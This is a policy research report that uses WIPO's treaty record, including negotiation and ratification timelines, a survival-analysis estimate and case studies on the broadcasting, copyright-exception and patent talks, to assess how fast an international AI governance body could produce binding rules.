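# How fast international bodies make binding rules: the WIPO treaty record and what it implies for an AI governance body

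## How an international rule becomes binding

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the United Nations agency for patents, copyright, trademarks and designs. Governments have negotiated treaties there for more than half a century. Some of those treaties took four or five years to write, some took two decades, and some subjects are still under negotiation. This record bears on how long any new international body will take to produce rules that states have to obey. Proposals for an international body to govern artificial intelligence (AI) have made that question pressing again, because the technology changes in months, much faster than treaties usually do.

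A binding rule is one that international law obliges a state to follow. States mostly make such rules by treaty, and a treaty obliges only the states that have formally accepted it. An organization can address a recommendation or declaration to all its members at once, but a government that ignores it breaks no law. WIPO produces both treaties and recommendations. In 2007 its General Assembly adopted the Development Agenda, a set of 45 recommendations meant to bring the needs of poorer countries into the organization's work. According to Deere Birkbeck's *The Governance of the World Intellectual Property Organization*, developing countries regularly invoke them in debates over WIPO's mandate. The recommendations obliged no country to change its law, yet delegates needed seven sessions between 2005 and 2007 to agree on them.

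Some agencies can make binding rules faster through tacit acceptance, under which a new rule binds every party that does not object by a deadline. A new WIPO treaty does not use this procedure and takes longer to become binding.

### WIPO as a yardstick

WIPO grew out of two nineteenth-century treaties, the Paris Convention of 1883 on patents and trademarks and the Berne Convention of 1886 on copyright, each with a small bureau to run it. The bureaus merged in 1893. According to WIPO's *Summary of the Convention Establishing the World Intellectual Property Organization*, states signed that convention in Stockholm in July 1967, it took effect in 1970, and WIPO became a specialized agency of the UN in 1974. A specialized agency is an autonomous organization tied to the UN by an agreement. By 2022 WIPO had 193 member states. Joining WIPO does not commit a state to the other treaties that WIPO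 administers.

WIPO's highest body is the General Assembly, which meets every year in Geneva. Only states vote, and each has one vote in the Assembly. Below it are committees open to all members. The committees for copyright, for patents, and for trademarks and designs date from 1998, and the one for genetic resources and traditional knowledge dates from 2000. A permanent secretariat prepares the committees' documents.

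WIPO's internal auditors counted 27 treaties in addition to its founding convention (*IOD GRC Opinion, Building Blocks*, 2026), and WIPO lists three of them as not yet in force. WIPO is a useful yardstick because one secretariat, working under one set of procedures for broadly the same membership, has serviced treaties that most countries joined and one that hardly any joined, and its committees still hold unfinished drafts. Its record also covers nearly all the treaties in its field, since in 2015 Deere Birkbeck found only two multilateral intellectual-property treaties outside WIPO.

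The WIPO record is a limited guide to how fast governments would agree on AI safety rules, because WIPO deals in commercial rights. Delegates there mostly weigh the interests of publishers, drug companies and designers against those of the people who use their work, and nobody expects a catastrophe if the talks last another year. Governments negotiating over AI safety might move faster because they are more frightened, or slower because they are more protective of an industrial and military lead.

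The other limit is money. WIPO expects income of 945 million Swiss francs for 2026 and 2027, about 96 per cent of it from fees for services such as international patent and trademark filing, according to its *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance*. A secretariat funded this way can support a negotiation for twenty years without governments growing tired of paying for it. A new AI body would probably depend on government contributions unless its founders gave it a service it could charge for.

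### One treaty from proposal to national law

The Marrakesh Treaty lets organizations for blind people copy books into braille, audio and other accessible formats and send the copies abroad. It went through every stage and is well documented. Before the treaty, a library for the blind that could legally make a braille edition in one country usually could not send it to another, because copyright exceptions apply only within national borders. A 2006 WIPO survey found that fewer than 60 countries had any special exception for accessible copies.

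According to an account WIPO gave shortly before the final conference, its copyright committee began considering in 2004 whether countries should harmonize these exceptions. In 2008 the World Blind Union, a federation of blind people's organizations, presented a draft treaty. WIPO's General Rules of Procedure (WIPO 1970, since amended) allow outside organizations to speak in committee when the chair invites them but not to submit proposals, so a government had to submit the draft. Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay did so on 25 May 2009, and Mexico joined them in 2010. Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that campaigned for the treaty, reproduces the text in *2009 Proposal by Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay, Relating to Limitations and Exceptions*.

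The United States, the European Union and the rightsholders' groups opposed the proposed treaty at first. In June 2010, the United States, the African Group and the EU each brought its own draft, as Knowledge Ecology International's *Previous draft treaty texts* shows. The committee then had four texts, and it took another two and a half years to make enough progress on a common one.

A committee cannot adopt a treaty. When the committee judges a draft ready, the General Assembly decides whether to call a diplomatic conference, the final meeting at which states settle and adopt the text. The Assembly agreed to call a conference for the blind readers' treaty at an extraordinary session in December 2012, with several issues still open. Delegates met twice more in Geneva to narrow those issues.

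The conference opened in Marrakesh on 18 June 2013 with 160 national delegations. One main committee negotiated the substance, such as who may make a copy and for whom. Another negotiated the final clauses, which set who can join and how many must join before the treaty takes effect. Smaller committees checked credentials and made sure the six language versions matched. On 27 June the full conference adopted the treaty by consensus, according to WIPO's *Report on the Outcome of the Marrakesh Diplomatic Conference* (2013). Adoption fixes a treaty's text but does not make it binding on anyone.

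Signing a treaty also does not, for most purposes, bind a state to it. At the close of the conference, 129 delegations signed the Final Act, which only records the conference, and within a year 80 states and organizations had signed the treaty itself. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Procedural and Legal Aspects*, written for a 2024 treaty on genetic resources, explains that a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but takes on the treaty's duties only by ratification, the formal act of accepting the treaty as binding. A state that never signed can become bound by accession. Either way, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs an instrument, and the government deposits it with WIPO's Director General.

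The Marrakesh Treaty needed 20 such deposits. Three months after the twentieth, it would enter into force, meaning it would become law for the states that had accepted it. India ratified first, in June 2014. Canada made the twentieth deposit on 30 June 2016, according to Managing IP's *Marrakesh Treaty brought into force by Canada accession*, and the treaty entered into force on 30 September. States negotiate the threshold for each treaty, and the genetic resources treaty needs only 15 deposits.

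The remaining step is national law, where a library would first notice any difference. Article 4 of the Marrakesh Treaty obliges every party to provide an exception for accessible copies in its copyright law. Other clauses are weaker. A party "may" extend the exception to public performance, and it "shall endeavor" to foster the exchange of copies across borders, a duty whose breach would be hard to prove. Even countries that already had exceptions might need to amend their laws before joining, according to Managing IP's *WIPO continues push for Marrakesh Treaty ratification*.

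Some governments join a treaty before they amend their laws to comply with it. According to WIPO's *Draft Report* (2026) of the treaty's assembly in July 2026, the president of the World Blind Union was still urging governments that had ratified to bring their copyright laws into line, and Cameroon, already a party, said it had not finished writing the treaty into national law.

### Where one state can hold things up

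On paper, no single state can block a WIPO treaty. Under the General Rules, a delegation can put its proposal to a vote if one other delegation supports it, and a simple majority decides by default. The General Assembly requires two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Diplomatic conferences fall outside the General Rules and write their own. Part of the rules for an earlier conference, on integrated circuits, survives as *Reconsideration of Matters Decided*. Those rules called for consensus as far as possible and, failing that, a two-thirds majority on matters such as which draft to negotiate from.

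In practice, WIPO's committees work by consensus, so a decision passes only when no state formally objects. An objection has few consequences for the objector but can delay a proposal for years. Proposals are most vulnerable in the committee, which has to agree that a text is ready, and in the General Assembly, which has to call the conference. One or a few members can often block progress, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's commentary *Can One Country Block Everything in WIPO?*, which mainly argues that the majority can get past such a block if it chooses to.

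By July 2022, two draft WIPO treaties had stalled. The draft on registering designs went back to committee work begun in 2006, and delegates had been negotiating the text of the other, on genetic resources, since 2010. The United States opposed sending them to diplomatic conferences. But at that month's Assembly it had called for votes to get past Russian objections to technical assistance for Ukraine, and the drafts' supporters, who were in the majority, saw a chance to seek a vote too. Developing countries wanted the genetic resources treaty and a group of high-income countries wanted the design treaty, so they proposed both conferences as a package and were ready to vote on it. The opponents abstained. WIPO announced the two conferences on 21 July, and delegates adopted both treaties in 2024.

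The Centre on Knowledge Governance calls this majority rule, and formally it was close to that. But the majority had held this power all along and used it only after more than a decade of stalled work, a deal linking two unrelated subjects, and a dispute about Ukraine.

A smaller group of countries can sometimes adopt rules on its own. In 2015 the 28 members of the Lisbon Union, the parties to an older agreement on product names tied to a place, called their own conference to revise it. The United States, South Korea and Japan objected, partly because they considered the revision a new treaty that concerned everyone. The Lisbon members admitted them as observers, who could speak but not vote, and adopted the new text, which had been in preparation since 2008.

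Once a treaty is adopted, states lose their veto and cannot stop others from ratifying. A government that stays out delays the rules only for itself, unless so many stay out that the treaty never gets the ratifications it needs to enter into force. The 1989 treaty on integrated circuits had three ratifications in 2015 and is still not in force.

### Three measures

WIPO sources differ on how long the Marrakesh Treaty took. Lung's *The Marrakesh Treaty*, a presentation from the organization's copyright division, counts four years of negotiation and three more to entry into force. WIPO's magazine article *Landmark treaty opens doors for the visually impaired* (2013) gives five years of negotiation. The four years run from the formal proposal in 2009, and the five run roughly from the World Blind Union's draft in 2008. Counting from the committee's first discussions gives nine years.

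Comparing treaties therefore requires consistent measures of time. Negotiation time runs from the first formal proposal or committee session on a subject to adoption. When the proposal and the session are years apart, as they are here, a single figure is misleading, so both starting points should be reported. Ratification time runs from adoption to entry into force.

| What the clock measures, for the Marrakesh Treaty | From | To | Length |
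|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation time, from first committee discussions | 2004 | June 2013 | about 9 years |
| Negotiation time, from formal proposal | May 2009 | June 2013 | 4 years 1 month |
| Final stage only, from the Assembly's mandate | December 2012 | June 2013 | 6 months |
| Ratification time | June 2013 | September 2016 | 3 years 3 months |
| Formal proposal to entry into force | May 2009 | September 2016 | 7 years 4 months |
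| Formal proposal to China's ratification | May 2009 | 2022 | about 13 years |

The last row points to the third measure, coverage, which is how much of the regulated activity takes place in states that the rule binds. When the Marrakesh Treaty entered into force, it bound 20 parties, half of them Latin American. Japan joined at the start of 2019, and China ratified three years later. WIPO's *Status of the Marrakesh Treaty* (2026) lists 103 parties covering 129 states in March 2026, because the European Union is one party with 27 member states. By July, Albania had brought the totals to 104 parties and 130 states, about two-thirds of WIPO's member states.

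The number of states that join a treaty is only a rough measure of its coverage, though. The Marrakesh Treaty regulates the copying and exchange of books, so its coverage depends on how many of the world's books, and of the readers who need them in another format, are in the countries that joined. One country with a large publishing industry adds more coverage than a dozen countries without one. The gap between membership and coverage would be wider for AI, because companies in a handful of countries build the most capable systems. An AI treaty could enter into force with twenty ratifications and still cover none of those companies.

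## The dates of WIPO's treaties and what they add up to

The Marrakesh Treaty took a little over seven years to go from formal proposal to binding law, which makes it one of WIPO's quicker treaties. The table compares it with ten others. The oldest is the Patent Cooperation Treaty of 1970, which created the filing service that still earns WIPO most of its income, and the newest are the two treaties of 2024. Where a committee took up a subject years before delegates started work on a treaty, the row shows both years.

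| Treaty | Talks began | Adopted | In force | Ratifications needed | Latest party count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent Cooperation Treaty (one application for patents in many countries) | 1966 | June 1970 | January 1978 | 8 | 159 |
| Madrid Protocol (the same for trademarks) | mid-1980s | June 1989 | December 1995 | 4 | about 115 |
| WIPO Copyright Treaty (authors' rights online) | 1991 | December 1996 | March 2002 | 30 | 119 |
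| WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty (musicians' and record producers' rights online) | 1992 | December 1996 | May 2002 | 30 | 115 |
| Patent Law Treaty (patent-office formalities) | 1995 | June 2000 | April 2005 | 10 | 44 |
| Singapore Treaty (trademark-office formalities) | 2002 | March 2006 | March 2009 | 10 | 57 |
| Beijing Treaty (film and television performers) | 1996 | June 2012 | April 2020 | 30 | 48 |
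| Marrakesh Treaty (books for blind readers) | 2004 or 2009 | June 2013 | September 2016 | 20 | 104 |
| Geneva Act of the Lisbon Agreement (product names tied to a place) | 2008 | May 2015 | February 2020 | 5 | more than 20 |
| Genetic resources treaty (disclosing the origin of genetic material in patents) | 2000 or 2010 | May 2024 | not yet | 15 | 4 |
| Riyadh Design Law Treaty (design-office formalities) | 2005 or 2006 | November 2024 | not yet | 15 | 4 |

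Most of the party counts come from WIPO's status lists, and a few needed updating for accessions in 2026. WIPO (2025) listed 118 parties to the Copyright Treaty in January 2025. The Bahamas became the next in July 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT) (1996)*), and joined the Performances and Phonograms Treaty on the same day. Two months earlier it had become the 159th member of the Patent Cooperation Treaty, according to IP-Coster, a patent and trademark filing firm.

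Nine of the eleven treaties are in force. Those nine took a median of about ten years from the start of treaty talks to entry into force. Singapore and Marrakesh were the quickest, at seven years each, and Beijing was the slowest, at 24.

The adoption dates are also uneven. New (2012) remarked in *WIPO Lauded For New Beijing Treaty On Audiovisual Performances* that before Beijing, WIPO's members had updated older treaties but had not managed to complete a major new one. They then completed the Beijing and Marrakesh treaties and the Lisbon revision within three years, but no others until 2024.

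### From adoption to entry into force

Knowledge Ecology International has tabulated how long treaties took to enter into force after they were adopted. Its list covers 29 intellectual-property agreements, a few of them made outside WIPO, and 21 agreements on other matters such as climate, tobacco and human rights. The median was 3.56 years for the intellectual-property agreements and 1.86 years for the others. The intellectual-property agreements were slower even though they needed fewer ratifications, with a median of five compared with twenty for the others.

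Several of KEI's dates are wrong. KEI says the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 entered into force in March 2009. It entered into force in March 1999, so it took a year and a half, not more than eleven years. For the Patent Cooperation Treaty, KEI gives dates in 2001 and 2002 and a wait of six months, but the treaty took seven and a half years to enter into force.

KEI's dates for the Singapore and Patent Law treaties are each exactly three months earlier than those in WIPO's *Singapore Notification No. 60* (2026) and *Patent Law Treaty* (2025). KEI probably recorded the date of the last ratification needed, three months before each treaty entered into force.

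The medians also cover only 24 of the 29 intellectual-property agreements and 19 of the 21 others, because the rest have no duration listed. Some of the missing treaties had not entered into force when KEI drew up its list. Excluding them makes ratification look faster than it was, because they are the slowest cases.

The table below is a recalculation that corrects the dates, adds Marrakesh, updates the treaties that have since entered into force, and drops an entry that listed an amendment as a treaty. Two intellectual-property agreements have never entered into force: the 1989 treaty on integrated circuits and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which a group of governments negotiated outside WIPO and finished in 2011. The last column counts both as slower than all the rest.

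| Median years from adoption to entry into force | KEI's figure | Corrected, treaties in force only | Corrected, all treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual-property agreements | 3.56 | 3.81 | 4.48 |
| Other agreements | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |

KEI's main finding therefore still holds, and the gap between the two groups grows. The Mine Ban error had raised the average of the other agreements by half a year but hardly affected their median.

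WIPO's own recent treaties were slower to enter into force than the longer list suggests. The nine that its members adopted between 1994 and 2015 took a median of 4.8 years. Yang wrote in *Beijing treaty on audiovisual performances ratified* that six to ten years was usual, but only the Beijing Treaty took that long among those nine.

Part of the Beijing Treaty's delay came from its threshold of 30 ratifications. Syria ratified first, in March 2013, and Indonesia made the thirtieth deposit in January 2020, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances*. With the same deposits, a threshold of 20, like Marrakesh's, would have brought the treaty into force in September 2018. A threshold of 15 would have done so in January 2017, more than three years before it actually took effect. A lower threshold would not have changed the positions of the United States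 and the United Kingdom, which signed in 2012 and 2013 and still have not ratified.

A very high acceptance threshold has also delayed change at WIPO. In October 2003 its members adopted amendments to its institutional rules that would, among other things, abolish a redundant governing body. The change to the WIPO Convention needs acceptance by three-quarters of the membership, or 135 states. By August 2023, according to WIPO (2023), 23 had accepted. As far as the record shows, nobody was campaigning against the amendments, but few governments had reason to hurry.

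A low threshold lets a treaty enter into force before large economies join. Germany, France and the United Kingdom had signed the Copyright Treaty by October 1997. They ratified it in December 2009, on the same day as 13 other EU countries and the EU itself. That was nearly thirteen years after the treaty was adopted and more than seven after it took effect for others. India joined in 2018.

The two treaties of 2024 are at the start of this process. Each has four ratifications or accessions and needs eleven more to enter into force. Malawi was the first to ratify the genetic resources treaty, in December 2024, followed by Uganda and Albania, and WIPO announced Peru's ratification on 8 July 2026. Another 41 states have signed that treaty without ratifying it, based on the status list of WIPO (2026) and Peru's later deposit. Albania, El Salvador, Georgia and Saudi Arabia have ratified or acceded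 to the design treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Riyadh Design Law Treaty*.

Four ratifications in about two years is a normal start for a WIPO treaty. The Copyright Treaty received its fourth after 21 months, the Beijing Treaty after 23, the genetic resources treaty after 25 and the design treaty after 19. The Copyright Treaty reached fifteen ratifications after 41 months and the Beijing Treaty after 51. If the genetic resources and design treaties follow a similar course, both would enter into force between early 2028 and mid-2029.

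That forecast assumes ratifications will speed up, as they did for the Copyright Treaty. At its present rate, the genetic resources treaty would not reach fifteen ratifications until 2032. The United States also actively opposes the treaty, according to Open AIR, an African research network on innovation.

### Talks that have not finished

Most treaties that WIPO's members adopt eventually enter into force, so ratification time is fairly easy to measure. Negotiation time is harder to measure because governments have brought many subjects to WIPO that still have no treaty, and a median taken only from finished treaties leaves those subjects out.

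Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive, because they know only the minimum time those patients will survive. Statisticians call such cases censored. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses both completed and censored cases, and it works as well for negotiations as for patients.

The estimate below is this report's own. It covers every subject on which a government or the WIPO secretariat put a treaty proposal before a WIPO committee after the start of 1990. Eighteen subjects qualify, and ten of them led to a treaty. Those ten treaties are the last nine in the table at the start of this section and the Geneva Act of the Hague Agreement, on the international registration of designs, which took from 1991 to 1999.

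| Subject without a treaty | Talks began | Years open by 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling disputes between states over intellectual property | 1990 | 36 | dropped in the 1990s |
| Protection of databases | 1996 | 30 | dropped in the 2000s |
| Broadcasters' rights | 1998 | 28 | under negotiation |
| Common standards for what can be patented | 2000 | 26 | halted in 2006 |
| Traditional knowledge | 2000 or 2010 | 26 or 16 | under negotiation |
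| Folklore and other traditional cultural expressions | 2000 or 2010 | 26 or 16 | under negotiation |
| Copyright exceptions for libraries and archives | 2004 or 2010 | 22 or 16 | under discussion |
| Copyright exceptions for teaching and research | 2004 or 2010 | 22 or 16 | under discussion |

The committee that produced the genetic resources treaty also handles traditional knowledge and folklore. It was holding its 53rd session in September 2026, according to WHO (2026), which ran an event alongside the session.

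Each duration is in whole calendar years and runs from the year treaty work began, which is the later one where the tables give two start years. Measured this way, the finished treaties took 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 8, 14, 16 and 18 years, with a median of 6.

To bring in the unfinished subjects, the method goes through the years in order and stops at each one in which delegates adopted a treaty. At each stop it takes the number of subjects still open just before, *n*, and the number adopted that year, *d*. The chance of getting past that year without a treaty is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these chances together gives the share of subjects still open after any number of years:

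S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …, for every stop up to year *t*.

| Years since treaty work began | Still open just before | Adopted | Chance of staying open | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 3 (Performances and Phonograms, Singapore, Marrakesh) | 15/18 | 83% |
| 5 | 15 | 2 (Copyright, Patent Law) | 13/15 | 72% |
| 7 | 13 | 1 (Lisbon) | 12/13 | 67% |
| 8 | 12 | 1 (Hague) | 11/12 | 61% |
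| 14 | 11 | 1 (genetic resources) | 10/11 | 56% |
| 16 | 10 | 1 (Beijing) | 9/10 | 50% |
| 18 | 5 | 1 (Riyadh) | 4/5 | 40% |

The median is 16 years, the point at which half the subjects still had no treaty. Every subject had been under way long enough to count up to that point, so the share without a treaty is the number without one divided by 18.

Treaty talks on four subjects began in 2010 and have run for only 16 years, so nobody can know yet whether they will still be open at 18. These subjects leave the pool after year 16, which reduces it from nine to five. One of those five, the design treaty, was adopted in its eighteenth year, so the share still open falls by a fifth, from 50 to 40 per cent. The curve then stays at 40 per cent because no subject has produced a treaty after a longer wait.

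The calculation counts the three abandoned subjects as still open because they never produced a treaty, which is debatable as a method. The more usual practice is to remove each subject in the year delegates stopped work on it, which assumes that it would otherwise have succeeded at the same rate as the rest. Both methods give a median of 16 years.

The starting point of 1990 is also arbitrary. It leaves out two sets of talks from the 1980s, one that produced the Trademark Law Treaty of 1994 and one on patent law that collapsed in 1991. Including them leaves the median at 16.

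The method assumes that a subject still open has the same prospects as others that were open for as long, which is probably too optimistic for some of these. It also treats the subjects as independent, although the genetic resources and design treaties reached their conferences as part of one deal. Eighteen subjects is also a very small sample, and Greenwood's formula, the simplest standard margin of error, gives a 95 per cent range for the median that starts at 7 years and has no upper limit.

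### Moving the start date

The genetic resources treaty took 24 years if counted from 2000, when WIPO set up the committee, as Open AIR does. The encyclopedia article *WIPO Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* dates the drafting from 2010, which makes it 14 years.

Estimates of how long the design treaty took differ less. Mondaq's *WIPO Adopts First Design Law Treaty* puts the negotiations at nearly two decades, and WIPO's Director General, Daren Tang, said 20 years when delegates adopted it, according to the encyclopedia article *Design Law Treaty*. The Beijing Treaty's preamble refers back to a resolution of December 1996, though performers in films had come up in earlier talks.

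| How the calculation counts | Median, finished treaties only | Median, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of treaty work | 6 years | 16 years |
| From the year the subject was first raised | 7.5 years | 19 years |
| From the start of treaty work, with traditional knowledge and folklore as one subject and the two sets of copyright exceptions as one | 6 years | 14 years |

Adding the unfinished subjects more than doubles the median on each of these counts. Counting related subjects together lowers the overall figure by two years, and is reasonable because some governments want a single text on traditional knowledge and folklore.

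The figure of 16 is less solid than this agreement suggests, because the data have a long gap in the middle. Seven of the eighteen subjects had a treaty within eight years of the start of treaty work, and none of the others had one before its fourteenth year. Counting from the year each subject was first raised shows a similar gap, with seven treaties in the first nine years and the next in the sixteenth.

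Because the median falls near the gap between about nine and fourteen years, a small change to the list can move it from one side to the other. Counting the related subjects as one and removing two of the three abandoned subjects leaves fourteen subjects and lowers the median from 14 years to 8. The pattern on either side of the gap depends less on the choice of subjects than any single median does. WIPO's members have either finished a treaty within about nine years or taken at least fourteen, and on eight of the eighteen subjects they have not finished at all.

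## The view that a worldwide treaty takes decades

People who doubt that governments will write binding rules for AI in time can point to WIPO's eight unfinished subjects and to several finished treaties that took more than a decade. The fullest argument for their view, Anton Leicht's essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, does not depend on WIPO. Leicht argues against what he calls a priori governance, meaning institutions, treaties or commitments that states set up before anyone has built the most powerful AI systems. He thinks "national interests, political incentives and insurmountable timing problems" make it nearly impossible.

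Leicht argues that a treaty without the United States would achieve little, because most of the leading models come from there and it controls much of the supply of the chips that run them. He sees no reason for the United States to want a treaty. It can regulate American companies under its own laws, and it wants trade or military concessions from other governments more than it wants them to regulate AI. Enforcement would also require inspectors to see how companies train their models, or who imports chips and where they end up. The United States and China guard that information as a strategic asset. Countries further behind in AI have little to bargain with, and the leaders may suspect them of wanting rules only to catch up.

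Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's example is the diffusion framework, an American plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He thinks India and the EU would have fought hard over their places if they had understood what was at stake. The example is weaker than he suggests, because EU commissioners did complain in public, and the US dropped the framework in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

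Under the heading "AI Moves Fast, Treaties Don't", Leicht argues that governments' idea of AI keeps changing while their delegates negotiate, so a bargain over deepfakes or copyright may look wrong once ministers are worried about jobs or weapons. He says this happened with the EU's AI Act. Ministry advisers began it as technical regulation of products. When AI became a political subject, ministers and heads of government took over, and they had little reason to respect compromises that their juniors had made with other purposes in mind, and the Act nearly failed. If Leicht is right, a long negotiation can go backwards, because each change of mind reopens points that delegates thought they had settled.

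He does expect some international rules, but only through narrow deals that leaders make in a crisis. His main precedents are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted an arms race once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships, and the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. He wants policy researchers to keep short, separable proposals ready for a crisis. Of the two precedents, only the naval treaty was binding. The Iran deal was a set of political commitments, and the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

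### Broadcasting

The longest negotiation still under way at WIPO fits Leicht's point about timing. Broadcasters want protection against signal piracy, the retransmission of a broadcast without permission. The Rome Convention of 1961 covers only wireless transmission, and WIPO's copyright committee has worked on an update since 1998. Much of what delegates now disagree about hardly existed then. According to a timeline by the Geneva Centre on Knowledge Governance, they were discussing webcasters by 2003 and catch-up television, which viewers watch after the live broadcast, by 2014.

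Most delegations accept that broadcasters should be able to stop live retransmission. The dispute is over what happens once someone records a broadcast, which copyright lawyers call fixation. Article 7 of the current draft would let broadcasters authorize or forbid recording. Article 8 would extend protection to stored programmes that viewers watch on demand. Broadcasters often do not own the films, music or journalism they carry. Libraries fear that they would need a broadcaster's permission for recordings that copyright law already lets them make.

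Rich countries disagree about how much the treaty should cover. According to *WIPO* (2026), a report by Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, the United States proposed a single right over simultaneous retransmission at the committee's session in May 2026. It argued that anything more exceeded the General Assembly's instructions. The United Kingdom wanted the treaty to cover catch-up and on-demand services, and the EU and Japan have long backed broad rights. Broad rights make commercial sense for broadcasters because a treaty about live signals protects less of their business as more of their viewers watch later.

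Twenty years ago the Assembly tried to settle the scope by telling the committee to keep to traditional broadcasters and to a "signal-based approach", which critics of Articles 7 and 8 read as ruling out rights over recordings. In 2006 delegates had dates for a diplomatic conference, 11 July to 1 August 2007, but the Assembly made it conditional on two special sessions agreeing on the treaty's objectives, scope and object of protection. The second session failed in June 2007. The Assembly had decided that, after a failure, delegates would go on negotiating from the existing draft. They have missed several more target dates since.

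| Year | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | conference in July 2007 | no agreement on scope |
| 2012 | a text that would allow a decision on a conference in 2014 | no conference, and in 2015 no agreed recommendation to the Assembly |
| 2019 | conference in 2020 or 2021 | committee still redrafting in 2022 |
| 2024 | conference in 2025, which some members thought possible | no consensus in April 2025 |

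Successive chairs have maintained a consolidated text of the treaty since 2015, according to the notes WIPO published with the current draft, and Third World Network counted eight revisions by May 2026. Intellectual Property Watch (2017), a Geneva news service, reported that members could not agree on whom and what to protect, and they still cannot. The 2026 draft still contained Articles 7 and 8, even though the chairs' summaries of 2023 and 2024 recorded a common understanding that the treaty "should not extend to any post-fixation activities".

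The chair writes the draft on his own authority, and the current draft has none of the square brackets that negotiators usually put around disputed wording. KEI's *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026), a statement against broad rights for broadcasters, criticized this in July. Without brackets, a delegation that opposes an article has to object again at every session. Redrafting has also failed to win support. In April 2025, according to Infojustice, the Latin American and Caribbean group was among those ready to take the text to a conference. By May 2026 the same group wanted clarity about the treaty's aims and scope before anyone considered a conference.

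There has been progress on the less disputed articles. In December 2025, as WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights* (2026) records, delegates raised no concerns about seven articles and supported four more in principle. The May session then asked the chair to write a separate paper with options on the remaining disputes. WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026) lists three areas for it:

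- the rights in Articles 7 and 8, together with the exceptions to them;
- whether a country must treat foreign broadcasters as well as its own or may insist on reciprocity;
- a clause on whether the treaty covers companies that transmit only over the internet.

The committee's chair also wrote an informal paper in 2008. The text WIPO published set out the main disagreements and two options "to find a way out of the impasse". Those options concerned how to proceed, while the new ones concern the disputed articles themselves, so the new paper has a somewhat better chance of succeeding. Delegates were to discuss the new options at the next session, which WIPO set for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

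Brazil proposed in May that if members again failed to agree on a conference, the committee should drop the subject and spend the time on AI and digital copyright. The chair noted the concern and moved on to adopting the agenda. Dropping a subject requires consensus, just as finishing it does, and the Assembly's instructions to the committee have no end date. The secretariat's report for the July 2026 Assembly invited members to direct the committee to continue its work on every subject in the report, as they had the year before. Agreeing to another year is the easy choice for a government that dislikes the draft but does not want to be blamed for ending the talks.

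### Two subjects that wait for each other

The same committee is negotiating exceptions to copyright, which let libraries, schools and researchers use works without the owner's permission. Chile persuaded it to adopt a work plan on them in 2005. In 2012 the General Assembly told it to work towards an "appropriate international legal instrument or instruments", according to Wolters Kluwer's *WIPO SCCR Breakthroughs on Copyright L&Es and Broadcast*, a legal blog post on the May session. That wording leaves open whether the result should be binding, which is the question on which members disagree most. The African Group wants a binding instrument and the EU opposes one.

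Delegates exchanged many draft texts until 2018. From 2019 the committee held information sessions instead, and during the pandemic WIPO suspended work on new rules. In May 2026 members asked the chair to combine their proposals into one informal paper on preservation, education and people whose disabilities the Marrakesh Treaty does not cover. Wolters Kluwer calls this a breakthrough, and it would open the first discussion of text in nearly a decade. The paper does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Brazil, which supports the work, said in May that it would accept either a binding instrument or a joint recommendation, according to the Geneva Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Breakthrough at SCCR48*.

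The African Group has tied the exceptions to the broadcasting treaty, a tactic negotiators call linkage. South Africa told the committee on the group's behalf that the two "should advance in tandem", and that the group would agree to a conference on broadcasting only if the exceptions made comparable progress. The EU wants the broadcasting treaty and resists binding exceptions, so the African Group is using its consent to the treaty as leverage for the exceptions.

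Linking two subjects can produce a treaty, as the 2022 deal on the design and genetic resources drafts showed, but it can also cause delay. Suppose each subject has a one-in-ten chance of becoming ready in any year, independently of the other. Each alone would take ten years on average. If neither can go ahead until both are ready, the average wait rises to almost fifteen years. To bring it back to ten, linking them would have to raise each subject's yearly chance to about 15 per cent.

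The African Group has good reason to accept that drawback, because a binding treaty on exceptions might never be ready on its own while the EU opposes it. The drawback mostly affects the governments that want a broadcasting treaty.

Linkage explains only part of the delay, because some members also object to the broadcasting draft itself. The African Group does so on much the same grounds as the United States, and Canada told the May session that the articles on recordings could not achieve consensus.

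### Patent law

The patent talks failed because governments could not agree on what to discuss. According to WIPO's *Draft Substantive Patent Law Treaty*, the patent committee decided in November 2000 to work towards common rules on the substance of patent law, such as what counts as a new or inventive product. It had a first draft six months later. Common rules would have made it easier for patent offices to rely on one another's examinations, which mattered most to the United States, Japan and Europe.

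A group of developing countries called the Friends of Development wanted a different treaty, one that covered protection for public-interest measures, technology transfer, curbs on anti-competitive practices, and disclosure of the origin of genetic material in patent applications, according to the trade diplomacy newsletter SUNS (2005). Negotiators had tried to narrow the agenda at a 2005 meeting in Casablanca by dividing six issues between two committees. The Friends of Development wanted to discuss the entire draft along with any new proposals. The United States called that "unmanageable, inefficient and unworkable", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Agreement Out Of Reach In WIPO Patent Harmonisation Talks*.

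Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Patent Harmonisation Effort Stalls Until September Assembly* (2006) reported that by April 2006 the United States and Japan wanted to negotiate four issues, while developing countries wanted nine others. Developing countries offered to take all 13 together if each had equal standing. Negotiating only the four would have required developing countries to give up their leverage over the nine before talks began, while negotiating all 13 would have let a dispute over any of the nine hold up the four.

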